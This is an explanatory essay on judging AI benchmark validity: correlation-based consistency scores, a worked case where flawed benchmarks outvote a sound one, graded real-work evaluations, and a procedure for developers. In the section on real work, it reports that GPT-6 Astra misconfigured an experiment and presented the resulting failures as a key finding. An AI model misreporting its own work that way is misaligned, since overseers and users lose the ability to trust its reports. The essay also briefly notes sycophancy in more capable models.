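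AIME 2024 had the lowest consistency with its peers but the highest quality score of the 15 benchmarks. This was possible because consistency hardly affects the quality score. It ranged only from 0.52 to 0.79, which changes the score by at most 0.04, while differences in alignment change it by up to 0.26. Qian and colleagues recommend minimum thresholds to developers for discriminability and alignment, but not for consistency.

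The low consistency may be mostly noise. Resampling the data gave AIME 2024 an estimate of 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.88. It was still the lowest in mathematics, but the interval overlapped all the others. The exam has only 30 problems, and three of the 11 models tied with five correct answers each, though they scored 7%, 49% and 52% on OlympiadBench.

The high quality score is not strong evidence for AIME 2024 either, because both of the other measures favour very hard tests. The standard deviations of the models' scores were similar, about 15 points on AIME 2024 and 12 on MATH-500, but dividing them by the average scores, about 19% and 71%, makes the difference large. By Schumacker's formula, the reliability of the scores was only about 0.8 on AIME 2024, compared with 0.98 on MATH-500. Alignment is reduced by inversions, which require the smaller model to get something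 right. The smaller Llama model solved no AIME problems, so the Llama family's alignment was automatically perfect.

Alignment also assumes that larger models should do better, which is reasonable for mathematics but not for every construct. Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models tended to be more sycophantic, so a sound benchmark of sycophancy could have many inversions.

### When most of the peers are wrong

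Suppose five benchmarks are all presented as tests of reasoning. Four of them use long, convoluted passages and mainly measure reading, while the fifth does measure reasoning. The four flawed benchmarks correlate at 0.9 with one another, and the fifth correlates at 0.4 with each of them.

These numbers could easily arise. If general ability accounts for 40% of the variance in scores on every benchmark, and reading accounts for another 50% on the four flawed ones, the flawed benchmarks will correlate at 0.9 with one another. The sound benchmark shares only general ability with them, so its correlation with each is 0.4.

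Each flawed benchmark has three correlations of 0.9 and one of 0.4:

(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.775

The sound benchmark averages 0.4. The thresholds in *Benchmark²* put the flawed benchmarks in the high-consistency range and the sound one at the bottom of the moderate range. A developer who dropped the least consistent benchmark would discard the only sound one.

Replacing one of the flawed benchmarks with a second sound one would help, but not enough. If the two sound benchmarks correlated at 0.9 with each other, each would average 0.525, still below the 0.65 of the three remaining flawed ones, because averaging favors the larger group.

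The full table of correlations is more useful than the averages because it would show two separate groups of benchmarks. A developer could then add a plain reading test. If the larger group correlated at 0.8 with it and the smaller group at 0.4, reading would be the likely explanation, and a relabelling test like that of Desai and colleagues would support the same conclusion. But someone would first have to suspect reading, because the correlations among the original five benchmarks would be exactly the same if the four were sound and the fifth were flawed.

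A more varied set of benchmarks is less likely to share a flaw. For its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI tries to choose benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. Diversity and difficulty are good reasons to include a benchmark in a reference set. Wide use is a weaker reason, because a benchmark can become popular without anyone validating it.

A broad index can be the wrong reference for a specialised benchmark. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. If a new programming benchmark put Fable first, its ranking would differ from the overall index but match the software engineering scores, which are the more relevant comparison.

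### Evidence from people's work

Correlations between benchmarks cannot show which group of benchmarks is right, so a developer needs evidence whose weaknesses differ from those of the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed giving models tasks from a person's job and having people judge the results, partly because "all the benchmarks seem to be running into the same bottlenecks".

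Epoch AI later did this with its own staff's work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart write that each model had its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. A model's score was the share of the requirements for a human employee that its work met. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, although Astra scored three points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

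*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November with newer models. None of the six models met the standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which topped the index. A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer expects.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) suggests several reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person who knew the work could recognise the set-up mistake, but a scoring rule that checked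 only for a clear finding might have given the report full marks.

With so few tasks, a difference between two models' grades is uncertain. Suppose one model averaged 20 points more than another on 11 tasks. If the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap would have a standard error of 7.5 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. If the standard deviation were 40 points, the standard error would be 12, and chance would be quite plausible. Epoch AI's tasks also come from one research organisation, so models might rank differently on another employer's work.

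If two models had the same index score but one was reliably better at tasks such as planning an experiment or designing a clear chart, that would be evidence against assuming that models with equal scores are equally useful for this kind of work. It would not show that the index is a bad measure of general ability, because these tasks involve judgment that the index may not have been designed to measure.

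The Remote Labor Index applies the same approach to freelance projects, including architecture, video and data analysis. People compare a model's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The best model had scored 2.5% when the index first appeared.

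Human graders make mistakes too, and a polished style may sway them, as it may sway Arena voters. But a project that a client would accept is valuable regardless of benchmark results, so the evidence does not depend on another benchmark being valid.

The main drawback of graded work is its cost, which limits the number of models that can be compared. With six models, an observed correlation of 0.70 between a benchmark and graded work would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.26 to 0.96. Graded work is therefore more useful for settling particular disagreements, such as which of two models is better at a task, than for estimating a correlation.

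### Agreeing enough and differing enough

A new benchmark's results are hard to believe if they disagree with those of all the established ones, but if they agree perfectly, they add no new information about how models rank. For example, someone who has already run OlympiadBench will learn almost nothing about the ranking from OmniMath. A duplicate can still be worth having if it is cheaper to run or less likely to be in the models' training data.

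No correlation can count against a new benchmark if we take agreement with other benchmarks as support for it and disagreement as evidence of their faults. The comparison of LiveBench with Chatbot Arena illustrates this problem. White and colleagues reported generally similar trends, then treated the remaining differences as a point in LiveBench's favour. They attributed the better results of two GPT-4 models on Arena-Hard to the use of GPT-4 as the judge, which is plausible because researchers already knew that GPT-4 was biased towards its own answers.

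Researchers can test the explanations separately. If GPT-4's bias caused the difference, the difference should shrink when another model judges the same Arena-Hard answers. If style explains Gemini's lead on the Arena, rewriting all the answers in one plain style should reduce that lead.

Outside evidence can also show whether the part of a new benchmark that differs from the old one is useful. Suppose the two correlate at 0.80, and the old benchmark correlates at 0.50 with expert grades of models' work. The old benchmark alone then accounts for 25% of the variance in the grades (0.50²). The share that both benchmarks account for together is

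R² = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

where a and b are the benchmarks' correlations with the grades and c is their correlation with each other. If the new benchmark correlates at 0.60 with the grades, the two together account for 36%, so the new one adds something. If it correlates at 0.40, they account for 25%, the same as the old one alone. The benchmarks agree equally well in both cases, but only in the first does the difference between them help to predict the grades.

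### A procedure for developers

After defining the construct and checking that the items fit it, the developer of, for example, a new multiple-choice reasoning benchmark could proceed as follows.

1. Choose several comparisons. These should include reasoning benchmarks in other formats, a knowledge benchmark in each format and an index of general ability that excludes all of them. Leave out any benchmark that borrows questions from the new one or from another on the list.
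2. Write down the expected correlations, with reasons, before testing any models. In the invented matrix, the new benchmark should correlate at about 0.65 with free-answer reasoning and 0.49 with free-answer knowledge. Name any models that should rank differently on the new benchmark, and say why.
3. Decide which results would lead to changing the benchmark or giving up the claim that it measures reasoning. Publish these decisions together with the predictions.
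4. Work out how many models the test needs. Detecting the difference between 0.65 and 0.49 with a probability of 80% takes roughly 100 unrelated models, nearly twice as many as Desai and colleagues had. With fewer, a failure to find the difference means little.
5. Run every benchmark on the same versions of the models, with settings that let each model answer properly. Repeat some runs to estimate reliability.
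6. Publish the whole table of correlations with confidence intervals that allow for related models. Report the results for closely ranked models separately.
7. Have experts grade a small sample of work that requires reasoning, without knowing which model produced it. Choose models that the new benchmark and the older ones rank differently.

If the predictions fail, the pattern of correlations suggests what to check first:

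| Result | First check |
|---|---|
| Low correlations with everything | Errors in running or scoring the test, then reliability and the range of models |
| High correlations only within the same format | The same questions in another format |
| Equally high correlations with reasoning and knowledge | Whether reasoning benchmarks still agree after allowing for general ability |
| A few models far out of place | Those models' answers and what is known about their training |
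| Low correlations only with other reasoning benchmarks | Whether the items fit the same definition of reasoning |

Suppose the correlation with free-answer reasoning is 0.40 instead of the expected 0.65, and repeated runs show that the new benchmark has a reliability of 0.5 instead of the expected 0.9. The lower reliability alone would reduce the correlation from 0.65 to about 0.48, which explains about two-thirds of the shortfall. Raising the reliability to 0.9 would take about nine times as many questions of the same kind and should raise the correlation to about 0.54. The developer would still have to explain the remaining gap, perhaps by giving the models worked examples to see whether unequal preparation is responsible.

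If the benchmarks still disagree after these checks, the experts' grades can help the developer decide which to doubt. The developer has reason to keep the new benchmark if the grades match its ranking, and to revise it if they match the older benchmarks' ranking. If the grades are inconclusive, the developer can still publish the benchmark under a narrower name that its items support, such as "logic puzzles".
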